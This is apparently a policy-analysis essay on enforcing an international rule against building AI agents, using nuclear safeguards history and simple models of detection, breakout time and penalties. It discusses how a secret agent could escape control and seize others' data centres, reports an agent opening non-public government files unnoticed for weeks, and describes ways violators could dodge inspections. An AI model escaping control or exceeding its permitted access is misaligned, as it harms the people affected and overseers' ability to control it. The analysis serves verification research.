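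*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) recounts that disarmament planners had thought of a remedy as early as 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written that year for the US government, proposed to put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. Because the authority couldn't stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil, the report proposed distributing them among the major countries. If one country seized its share, the others could do the same and nobody would get a monopoly. In 1984 Jonathan Schell, a writer and campaigner for disarmament, developed the idea by proposing to abolish nuclear weapons but let countries stay ready to make them again, so that "factory would deter factory". The strategist Herman Kahn, who had little else in common with Schell, also thought that a capacity to mobilise quickly would remove the advantage of breaking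 out of a treaty.

In the formula, this remedy makes G smaller without changing the chance of detection or the penalty. Ford describes several problems with it. Countries could race to rearm in a crisis, much as Schelling feared, and the plants meant to deter cheating would be tempting targets for a first strike. A country might also lose the ability to rearm as its experts retired and its equipment aged.

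A tool-only rule provides part of the remedy itself, because it lets developers keep their chips, engineers and most capable tools. Tools are easy to convert into agents, which makes inspection harder but also means that a country that discovered a rival's secret agent could convert its own tools. A ban on large AI clusters would leave that country with much less to convert.

The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning when it says that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little among Plan A's 200 million, but might matter if governments dismantled the chip industry. It imagines the second case in 2040, with negotiations over how to restart AI development making no progress. By then the covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better than they were in 2030, and the covert project is only a few years from fully automating AI research.

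According to a reply in *Additional research for Plan A*, the difference arises because algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't. Plan A therefore lets computing power grow and holds back new algorithms. Probably nothing would stop a secret project from working out the forbidden algorithms itself, but it would have to run them on far fewer chips than everyone else had.

However, a secret agent could have more resources to exploit in a world full of chips. If it outwitted everyone, it might take over other people's data centres and robots. In a world without them, its owner would first have to build factories, which other countries would see. The AI Futures Project said it wasn't obvious which effect would be larger.

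Under a tool-only rule, large permitted clusters would reduce the advantage of a small hidden one, but they would also give a state more places to convert chips secretly. A state that feared hidden training most would want everyone to keep plenty of chips, while a state more worried about conversion might prefer fewer, because inspectors could watch them more closely. Spreading the permitted chips across countries would help, because if one country owned nearly all of them, the others would have little to convert when it cheated. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear plants.

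The capacity to respond could also fade, as Ford feared for nuclear weapons. If nobody lawfully built an agent for ten years, the people who knew how would have moved on to other work, unless the parties kept some of them in practice.

### The danger to the violator

A government that builds a very capable agent may lose control of it, and would then be among the first to suffer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's proposed agreement to halt dangerous AI development, list human extinction among the possible results of building superintelligence too early. Leaders who believe anything like this have a reason not to cheat, whether or not inspectors would catch them.

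Suppose a secret agent is worth 100 if its owner stays in control, but there is a 30% chance of losing control, at a cost of 200. All three numbers are illustrations. The expected gain is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 70 − 60 = 10

With a penalty of 10 for getting caught, the threshold is back at 50%. It would be 91% for the same prize without the danger of losing control. If the chance of losing control were more than a third, the agent wouldn't be worth building even if there were no verification.

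The result is very sensitive to the leader's beliefs. At a 20% chance of losing control, the expected gain is 40 and the threshold is 80%. At a 10% chance, the gain is 70 and the threshold is 88%. The calculation also counts only the harm the leader cares about. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, but a ruler who cares little about foreigners, or expects to be dead before things go wrong, will leave out most of the damage.

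So leaders who doubt the danger, or expect to manage it, aren't deterred by it. It matters why they doubt it. With the same invented numbers, three leaders might see the choice like this:

| What the leader believes | Expected gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are weak, so the prize is 10 and the danger is negligible | 10 | 50% |
| Agents are powerful, with a 30% chance of losing control | 10 | 50% |
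| Agents are powerful and my scientists can control them | 100 | 91% |

The leader to worry about is impressed by agents and confident in the people who build them. People who think AI is overrated are not much of a problem, because they expect little from an agent. Confidence in the builders is easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues count several private projects that aim to build superintelligence, and these have gone ahead despite warnings about the consequences from some of the field's most eminent scientists. This confidence would probably grow inside a covert project, since researchers who thought the work too dangerous would leave or refuse to join.

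Fear may also lead a violator to cheat on a smaller scale. The danger presumably grows with an agent's abilities, so a cautious government could build one that is useful but, it hopes, too weak to escape. Two governments that both fear AI might agree on very strict limits, and each could still gain by slightly exceeding them. Fear would then prevent the worst violations, but inspectors would still have many smaller ones to find.

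Fear of building a dangerous agent deters a government least when it suspects that its rival is cheating. If the rival is going to build such an agent anyway, following the rule no longer keeps the country safe. In the extreme case, the leader thinks the danger will be the same whatever the country does, so the risk does not affect the decision and the threshold returns to 91%. Evidence that the rival is complying therefore discourages the rival from cheating and also helps keep the government afraid to build its own agent.

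## How early detection must come

The threshold formula depends on how likely inspectors are to detect a violation, but not on when they detect it. If they discover a secret agent after it has finished the work its owner wanted, they can still punish the owner but can no longer stop the owner from benefiting. Timely detection was one of Nitze's three tests, and nuclear inspectors have expressed it in days and kilograms since the 1970s.

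### A deadline for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments aren't taking material from them for weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a critique of the agency's standards, quotes its official objective: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The document that set this objective didn't define "significant" or "timely". After several years of work, an advisory group gave the agency numerical definitions in 1977, as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

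A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The conversion time is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) says that detection should take about as long as conversion, and sets these goals:

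| Material | Conversion time | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the country has already built the factories it needs, practised with substitute materials and tested every other part of the bomb.

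Inspectors can't measure every item in a store, so the agency also chooses how likely they should be to notice a theft. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as the high level and 20% as the low one, and the IAEA's 2022 edition includes a medium level of 50%. The number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is how many of them a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A thief needs eight of them, so inspectors must check 26 for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty container. For a 20% chance they need to check only three.

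The formula is less reassuring for agents, which may occupy very few servers. If a secret agent occupies 50 of the 1,000 servers in a data centre, inspectors who check 46 have a 90% chance of checking at least one of the 50. If it occupies a single server, they have to check 900 for the same chance. They also have to recognise the agent, and its owner might move it to a server they have already checked. Nuclear plant operators can use a similar trick, lending material to another plant for the day of an inspection. Inspectors counter this by inspecting both plants at once.

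Cochran accepts that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7–10 days. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the goal for detection is a month, since a well-prepared country could finish the parts before inspectors were expected to notice anything. He thinks even a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the agency's staff wouldn't have time to report to its governing board, or the board to the UN Security Council. The agency also doesn't always meet its goals. FDD (2017) reports that in 2000 the agency fully met the timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at 85% of the facilities that held them.

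### How Iraq escaped notice

All these deadlines apply to material that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the facilities Iraq had declared there occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on a nuclear weapon in some of the other buildings and at other sites. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme went undetected for a decade. Baute explains that governments had assumed treaty members would keep their promises, so they thought inspectors needed only to check what each member declared.

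Inspectors learned how large Iraq's nuclear programme was only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war, when the Security Council ordered it to disclose everything. Iraq still tried to hide the evidence. The first team found stripped buildings and signs of burned records. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that as soon as the inspectors had left, Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha, which were magnets for enriching uranium.

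The second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but Iraq refused to let the inspectors in for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. Within days Iraq admitted to several methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

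Iraq had also tried something closer to conversion. Shortly after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme that it described to inspectors only in August 1995, according to an IAEA report from that year. Baute says Iraq tried to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. The IAEA was already inspecting that fuel, but only twice a year. By the glossary's figures, a fully prepared country could have turned used fuel into bomb parts between two visits. Iraq wasn't fully prepared, because it had not finished designing the weapon.

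The discovery led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it has to describe much more of its nuclear work, and inspectors can visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They also take dust samples, which can reveal enrichment long after a cleanup. Baute thinks Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. He was defending his own agency, but the claim is plausible for buildings a short walk from the ones inspectors were visiting.

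Small hidden plants are still a problem. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to enrich about one bomb's worth of uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts, which is roughly what 140 H100s use.

The new protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that this is typical. Inspectors' tools improve in jumps after a crisis, while the technology that helps a country build a bomb in secret improves steadily, because companies develop it for other purposes. The paper's model of this pattern uses assumed numbers and is not a forecast. This lag would probably be a bigger problem for agents, since methods of building them can change a great deal in six years.

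### The chance of detection in time

For agents, the counterpart of conversion time is the breakout time T, which runs from the start of a violation until it yields its benefit. Suppose monitoring reveals a violation at a constant rate h per month, and an effective response takes R months. Detection is then timely only if it comes in the first T − R months. Since the chance of staying hidden for t months is exp(−ht), the chance of timely detection is

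1 − exp(−h(T − R))

if T is longer than R, and zero if it isn't. At a rate of 0.1, inspectors need ten months on average to discover a violation. The first column of results below combines that rate with a six-month response, and the others change one number at a time. All the inputs are invented.

| Breakout time T | h = 0.1, R = 6 | h = 0.2, R = 6 | h = 0.1, R = 3 | h = 0.1, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
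| 24 months | 83% | 97% | 88% | 90% |
| 9 months | 26% | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

When breakout takes two years, better monitoring helps more than a faster response. If it takes nine months, doubling the rate of detection helps exactly as much as halving the response time. If it takes three months, monitoring doesn't help unless the response takes less than three months, even if inspectors discover the violation on the first day. Cochran made a similar complaint about nuclear safeguards, that diplomacy takes longer than making the bomb.

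The formula also shows how long a breakout has to take before timely detection can deter it. If a violator loses L when the response comes in time and gains G otherwise, the chance of timely detection has to exceed G / (G + L), which means

T > R + ln(1 + G/L) / h

With a detection rate of 0.1 per month and a six-month response, T must exceed 13 months when the gain equals the loss, 30 months when it is ten times the loss, and 52 months when it is a hundred times the loss. These figures are somewhat too high, because late detection would usually bring some punishment too.

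Assuming a constant detection rate is convenient but often wrong. A hidden cluster may be easy to notice while it draws power and almost impossible to notice once its owner switches it off. The assumption works best for inspections at unpredictable times. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a company can convert a tool on the second, use it for two days and restore it with no risk from the visits. Inspectors who come at random, once a month on average, have about a 6% chance of arriving during those two days.

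### How long an agent takes

The IAEA's conversion time ends when the metal parts are ready. An agent usually has to work for a while before its owner benefits, so its breakout time is the time needed to get the agent plus the time the agent needs to do its job. Suppose a company wants a secret agent for a research project that would take the agent eight months, and assume again that h is 0.1 and R is six months:

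| Violation | Time to get the agent | T | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 12 months | 20 months | 75% |
| Conversion | A weekend | 8 months and a weekend | 19% |
| Retention | None | 8 months | 18% |

The 12 months for hidden training are a guess. The computing alone takes at least four months by Aguirre's figures, and the developer first has to acquire the chips and find somewhere to run them. A developer that already has a capable tool can convert it into an agent without any of those steps, though a poor tool could need months of further training. A company that has kept an agent from before the rule can use it on the first day.

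The table probably overstates the chance of timely detection for the last two violations, conversion and retention. It assumes the same detection rate for all three, but these two leave less evidence. If the detection rate for conversion is only 0.03 a month, the chance of detecting it in time falls to about 6%.

Better agents also leave less time for detection. If the agent could finish the research in four months instead of eight, the chance of acting in time would fall to 63% for hidden training and to zero for the other two, where the work would be done before a six-month response could take effect. An inspectorate that kept the same staff and methods while agents improved could therefore lose its small chance of acting in time, even if no one became better at hiding.

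Some violations have no single deadline. A company that uses a secret agent for office work benefits a little every day, so earlier detection always reduces its gain. With the same numbers, the company would expect to run the agent for ten months before anybody noticed and another six before anybody stopped it. If it kept its profits, the fine would have to exceed 16 months of them to deter it. Cutting the response to one month would reduce that to 11. A slow response is still useful here, though it would be useless if the agent were designing a weapon or a better agent.

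### Why copied weights are hard to take back

Nuclear inspectors can undo much of a violation that they detect late. They removed six grams of secretly produced plutonium from Iraq in 1991, and according to Baute the country had no material usable in a weapon by early 1994. To try again, Iraq would have had to find or make more.

An AI system's equivalent of that plutonium is its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A developer who gets caught can hand over the file, delete it from every known machine in front of inspectors, and still have a copy on a hidden disk. Inspectors can track 8 kg of plutonium into and out of a plant, but they can't prove that no other copy of a file exists.

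Daley says that a regime which detects a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He is discussing declarations of large training runs, but the distinction matters at least as much under a tool-only rule. A warning gives other parties time to stop the agent from being built, whereas learning afterward that a rival has one only helps them prepare.

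If the aim is to prevent the agent from existing, a response must stop hidden training before it ends, well before the agent would have done its work. Suppose the developer in the table spends 12 months acquiring chips and training. A six-month response then has to begin by month six instead of month 14, and the chance of detecting the project early enough falls from 75% to 45%.

Late detection also makes the next violation quicker. If a developer loses its hidden chips but keeps a copy of the weights, it no longer needs 12 months to get an agent, only enough chips to run one. Inspectors who had a fair chance of stopping a slow violation now face a case of retention.

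However, a stolen or hidden copy is less useful than a running agent, because nobody can use the weights without chips. Inspectors who keep track of chips can therefore limit what a copy does even when they can't locate it. But they can't take back what the agent has already produced, such as a weapon design or a list of security holes in other people's software. These outputs will often be small enough to copy too.

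### A delay of at least six weeks

In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, about six to eleven weeks earlier. OpenAI owned the agent, could read its records and wasn't trying to hide the activity. Outsiders could take longer to detect such activity because they would have less access and might face deliberate concealment, like the falsified logs in the Hugging Face break-in.

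But the case doesn't measure how quickly inspectors would detect a secret agent. OpenAI already knew that the agent existed, but not that it had taken one particular action among the very large number that agents take. Inspectors under a tool-only rule would have to discover that an agent existed, and they might do so from weeks of unusual activity without identifying any single action. They would also be looking for agents on purpose. On the other hand, this agent had interacted with somebody else's computer system, which creates a second set of records that a purely internal agent wouldn't leave.

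This delay is a poor basis for estimating h, because it can be measured only for incidents that somebody eventually discovers. An average delay of two months would imply a rate of 0.5 a month, and a 78% chance of timely detection when breakout takes nine months and the response takes six. But the cases that nobody has noticed may have gone on much longer, and leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is. Iraq's programme, for example, would have been left out of such an average until 1991.

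Trials with planted agents would give a better figure if the people running them recorded how many days each search took. Governments could start such trials before agreeing on a rule. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and wants short rounds of joint testing that cover both what each method can detect and how quickly it gives a warning.

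### Gaining time

Inspectors gain the most time by looking for the earliest step of a violation that leaves evidence. According to the 2022 glossary, the IAEA does this by listing every plausible sequence of steps from ordinary nuclear material to a weapon and setting detection goals for the steps along the way. For hidden training, the first step is acquiring chips. If inspectors notice missing chips in the second month of a 20-month violation, they have far more time to respond than if they notice only the finished agent.

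Daley recommends checks during training for chips that inspectors know about. The chips could keep a cryptographic record of their work and report it continuously, so a forbidden run would show up within days instead of at the next audit. This could catch a developer training a tool to act as an agent, but it would miss hidden chips and any tool converted into an agent with ordinary software and no further training.

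A rule can also slow a violation down. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses a loophole in the institute's proposed halt to dangerous AI development, which is a different agreement from a tool-only rule. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but a violator could avoid this by spreading a training run over thousands of smaller clusters connected by the internet. MIRI now wants owners to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory as well. Based on a simulation, it calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. More sites should lengthen the breakout time and make a leak more likely.

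Nothing comparable works for an agent that already exists, except making chips harder to get or use. For retention, almost all the improvement would have to come from faster detection and response.

Inspectors spend part of the response time waiting for access. Three days were enough for Iraq to move its magnets, and a developer could delete an agent from a server in minutes. Even the two hours' notice in the Additional Protocol would be too long for software unless something preserved the evidence. A method the IAEA uses at some fuel plants might also work for AI. Operators send details of their activities to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, before they know whether inspectors are coming. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the plant with the record. A data centre could deposit a sealed record of its workloads every hour, so its owner couldn't rewrite the record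 after hearing about an inspection.

Confirming a suspicion takes longer. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they had four years of preparation and very broad powers, yet they needed three months to deal with most of the concerns governments had raised, and the head of the IAEA still asked for more time. The parties must then decide how to respond. Suppose a six-month response consists of three months to confirm the violation, two to agree on consequences and one to carry them out. Agreeing on the consequences in advance, as Daley recommends, would cut R to four months and raise the chance of timely detection in the eight-month retention case from 18% to 33%.

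Automatically pausing the suspect machines while inspectors investigate could cut R to about a week and raise the chance to about 54%. But the parties would be acting before they had confirmed a violation. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests so that only about 1% of honest results look like a theft. At that rate, monthly checks of 1,000 honest data centres would cause about 120 mistaken pauses a year. The owners would soon demand stronger evidence before any pause, and waiting for it would use up some of the time saved.

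## What has to happen after detection

Detecting a violation does nothing to the violator unless somebody acts on the evidence. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), while officials were debating how well seismographs could police a nuclear test ban. He concluded that the risk of detection alone won't deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. His better-known article on the subject, "After Detection—What?", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

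### Putting Iklé's question into numbers

Suppose inspectors detect 90% of violations and governments respond effectively to half of those. A violator then faces a 45% chance of an effective response (0.9 × 0.5) and otherwise keeps the benefit. If the benefit equals the loss from an effective response, deterrence requires a chance above 50%, so the violator will cheat despite a 90% chance of being detected. Perfect detection would raise the chance of an effective response only to 50%, which is still not enough. With detection still at 90%, responding effectively to 60% of detected violations would raise it to 54%.

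What counts as an effective response is less obvious. Iklé divided military responses into two kinds (Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. A punitive response goes further and leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

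Iklé thought restorative responses deterred poorly, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". The threshold formula gives the same result. If the worst that can happen is a return to equality, the violator's loss is zero, and only a response that was certain to follow would deter it.

Punitive responses deter better but place a heavier burden on the injured country. Iklé said it would have to accept a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He expected governments to avoid this when other plans seemed more important than a past evasion. He also expected little help from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Since a violator could count on all this, Iklé wanted governments to study how it might escape punishment as carefully as how it might escape detection.

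### Six years over a radar

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a good test of Iklé's argument because almost nobody disputed the evidence. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. This one was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was 270 feet tall. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, report that American agencies agreed from the start that it broke the treaty, though they disagreed about its purpose. It still took the two governments six years to settle the matter:

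| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 1983 | The United States discovers the radar |
| Later in 1983 | It complains to the treaty's joint commission, and the Soviets reply that the radar is for tracking objects in space |
| January 1984 | Reagan tells Congress that the radar is "almost certainly" a violation |
| February 1985 | He drops the "almost certainly" |
| October 1985 | The Soviets offer to stop building if the Americans stop work on radars in Greenland and Britain |
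| May 1988 | Gorbachev offers to remove the equipment if both sides promise not to leave the treaty |
| September 1988 | He offers to turn the site into an international space centre |
| September 1989 | He agrees to dismantle the radar without conditions |
| October 1989 | His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admits a "clear violation" |
| May 1990 | Dismantling begins |

The Soviets used most of the delaying tactics available to a violator, including an innocent explanation, partial offers and counter-accusations. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet negotiating paper from November 1987, responds to the American charge by complaining about the new American radar in Greenland. Shevardnadze signed it along with the heads of the defence ministry and the KGB. Two years later he told the Soviet parliament that the Soviet station, "as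 big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989). He also said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, a claim Koch and her co-authors find impossible to believe.

Former Soviet officials say the government first chose a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but found that building on permafrost would be difficult and expensive. They say it knew a radar at Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected the Americans to treat this as a technicality. American defence officials rejected the cost explanation and thought the Soviets chose the site to direct missile defences. Koch and colleagues conclude that, in either case, the Soviets expected detection and thought they could tolerate the response. When the treaty was signed, Americans had considered an illegal radar very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect one,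 an assumption Iklé had warned against eleven years earlier.

The United States eventually got its way by withholding new nuclear arms agreements, which the Soviets wanted. In 1988 it declared that such agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the Krasnoyarsk radar, and said it might declare a "material breach", a legal step towards leaving the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* also suggested making it easier for the Soviets to comply by letting them salvage some of their investment for other uses. Koch and colleagues credit steady American pressure but doubt it would have worked as well without the change to Gorbachev's government.

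The delay did little military harm because the radar was still unfinished when Gorbachev abandoned it. If a company had converted a tool into an agent over a weekend, the agent would have been running for all six years.

Koch and colleagues also examined German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme. Krasnoyarsk was the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully with the violation corrected. In the other three, the violator usually cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. For example, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq. Koch and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed because they picked cases in which somebody cheated. The sample shows how enforcement fails, but it can't show how often the fear of a response prevents a violation.

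The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that Washington is typically "loath" to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is generally sceptical of arms control, and its own radar study describes two administrations that refused to compromise for six years. But the motive it describes is real. A government that accuses its partner of building a secret agent may lose the inspections the rule gave it, and it may prefer a rule that is sometimes broken to no rule at all.

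### When most accusations are wrong

Evidence about a secret agent will rarely be as clear as a 270-foot building. Suppose a tool-only rule covers 1,000 companies, 2% of which cheat, and monitoring flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of the honest companies. It would flag 16 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest companies, so only about 25% of the 65 flagged companies would be guilty. A government that punished every flagged company would punish about three honest ones for each cheat.

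The obvious remedy is to look again before punishing anyone. Suppose inspectors return to the flagged companies with further tests that are as accurate as the first and independent of it:

| Positive results required | Cheats caught | Honest companies accused | Chance that an accused company is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | About 13 of 20 | 2 or 3 | 84% |
| 3 | About 10 of 20 | Almost none | 99% |

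A second inspection removes nearly all the false accusations but misses about three of the cheats, which is usually worth it. It has to be a different kind of test, or it will flag the same honest companies again. A visit or an interview with their engineers might clear them.

Inspections can also discourage cheating before they catch anyone. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) considers how inspections affect both the chance of detection and how much a violator gains from evasion. For example, a company that fears a surprise visit may have to run its agent on fewer machines or shut it down often, and so get less work out of it.

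Requiring more positive inspection results makes an effective response less likely and delays it. Suppose each inspection has an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and governments respond effectively to 80% of confirmed cases. A cheat then faces a 64% chance of an effective response if inspectors need one positive result, 51% if they need two, and 41% if they need three. If deterrence requires at least a 50% chance, requiring a third result would make cheating worthwhile. If each extra inspection took two months, a company earning $10 million a month from its agent would also make $40 million between the first and third results, and it could use that time to destroy evidence.

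Hasty punishment weakens deterrence when it falls on honest companies, because a company that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If honest companies face a chance f of wrongful punishment, the chance of punishing a violator has to exceed (G + fL) / (G + L) rather than G / (G + L). When G equals L, a 5% risk for honest companies raises the threshold from 50% to 52.5%, and a 30% risk raises it to 65%.

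Mistakes also make the next accusation less believable. Roberts recalls that when the Reagan administration accused Moscow and forces it backed of spreading toxic "Yellow Rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, many American allies weren't persuaded. The Clinton administration apparently failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in the punishment. A government accused of running a secret AI agent could dispute many technical details.

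Governments can reduce the trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If the chance of guilt is 25%, acting makes sense when the benefit of stopping a real violation is more than three times the harm of acting against an honest company. At 84%, the benefit only has to exceed about a fifth of that harm. So an alarm could justify preserving records, sending inspectors or briefly pausing a few machines, but governments would wait for confirmation before cancelling a licence or imposing sanctions.

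### Stopping the violation or punishing it

Pausing the machines is a form of denial, while a fine or a trade embargo is punishment. Punishment can wait for proof, since a court can collect a fine years later. Denial usually has to come before there is proof, but a mistake is easier to correct if inspectors have only switched off some computers.

Denial by itself deters expensive violations much better than cheap ones. Suppose a secret agent would be worth 100 to its owner, and that getting one costs 40 by hidden training or 2 by conversion. If the authorities stop the project before it pays off, the owner has lost only what it spent. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of being stopped exceeds 60% for hidden training and 98% for conversion. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) Adding a fine of 50 makes a large difference:

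| Violation | Cost of trying | Chance needed with denial alone | Chance needed with denial and a fine of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Conversion | 2 | 98% | 65% |

A developer that can convert a tool into an agent with almost no resources has little reason not to try, even if it expects inspectors to stop it nearly every time. Iklé raised the same objection to restorative measures. A tool-only rule would need punishment mainly for this reason. It would also need denial, mainly because some agents might be valuable enough to their owners to outweigh any penalty a court could impose.

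### Fines, licences and prison

The EU AI Act gives an idea of how large a penalty legislators have been willing to set. The maximum fine for a company that makes general-purpose AI models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows companies to build agents, so it is a guide only to the size of the penalty.

A fine of €15 million is severe for a small company. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could lose three-quarters of a year's revenue. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face at most €300 million. A secret agent that added €100 million a month to the company's profit would cover that fine in three months.

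Suppose the agent's total profit was €1 billion, a tenth of the company's yearly turnover, and the chance of an effective response was 45%, as in the earlier example. If the company could keep its profit, deterring it would take a fine of more than about €2.2 billion, or 22% of turnover. If the authorities also confiscated the profit from every violator they caught, a fine of about €1.2 billion would be enough. Both fines are far above 3% of turnover. Confiscation nearly halves the necessary fine, but the authorities would have to work out which profits came from the agent, and the company would have a strong incentive to attribute them to something else.

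Taking away a company's licence would also cost it the profit from its lawful business. If the same company earned €2 billion a year in profit from permitted tools, a two-year ban would cost it €4 billion, well above the €2.2 billion needed to deter it. Such a ban would require a licensing system for tools. It would also hurt customers, and a government might hesitate to close a company whose tools run hospitals or tax offices. If executives expect the government to back down, the threat won't deter them. A smaller penalty, such as a ban on new products while existing services continue under supervision, would be more credible.

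Aguirre would make executives and board members personally liable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would extend penalties to individual researchers. It would require each country to punish people and organisations that did forbidden research, severely enough to deter them but in proportion to the violation. The draft restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, whereas a tool-only rule would have to penalise building an agent even with well-known methods.

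This has two difficulties. Senior executives can avoid asking questions and then blame a junior engineer. And an engineer who has worked on a secret agent may keep quiet because reporting it would be a confession. Immunity for the first person to report a project would help, and competition authorities already use a similar method against price-fixing cartels. The MIRI draft would also set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

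Penalties can be combined with rewards. Scher and his co-authors point to the International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994 and kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. A tool-only rule might put some agent developers out of a job, and paying them to build tools would be safer than relying on the threat of prison.

### Sanctions and matching

States don't pay fines to authorities they haven't agreed to obey, so other states have to punish violations. The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement. Export controls could both punish a country and deny it the means to build many agents, but they would do little about an agent already running on chips the country owns.

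Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful, reporting that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea during its nuclear crisis in the 1990s. Governments have also learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. But countries that don't feel threatened rarely want to take on the burden of enforcement. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. A secret AI agent in one country might seem an equally remote threat to most others, unless they believed that it could escape or make its owner dominant.

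The United States and China would be the hardest countries to punish. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement enforced by a coalition that the two would lead, which makes sense against smaller countries. But if one of the two cheated, the other would have to lead sanctions against its partner, and many countries trade too much with both to join willingly.

For a state that has kept its chips and engineers, the easiest response is to match the violator by converting its own tools into an agent. This limits the violator's lead but, as Iklé's argument implies, leaves the violator no worse off than if the rule had never existed. It also creates a second agent, when the rule was meant to prevent any.

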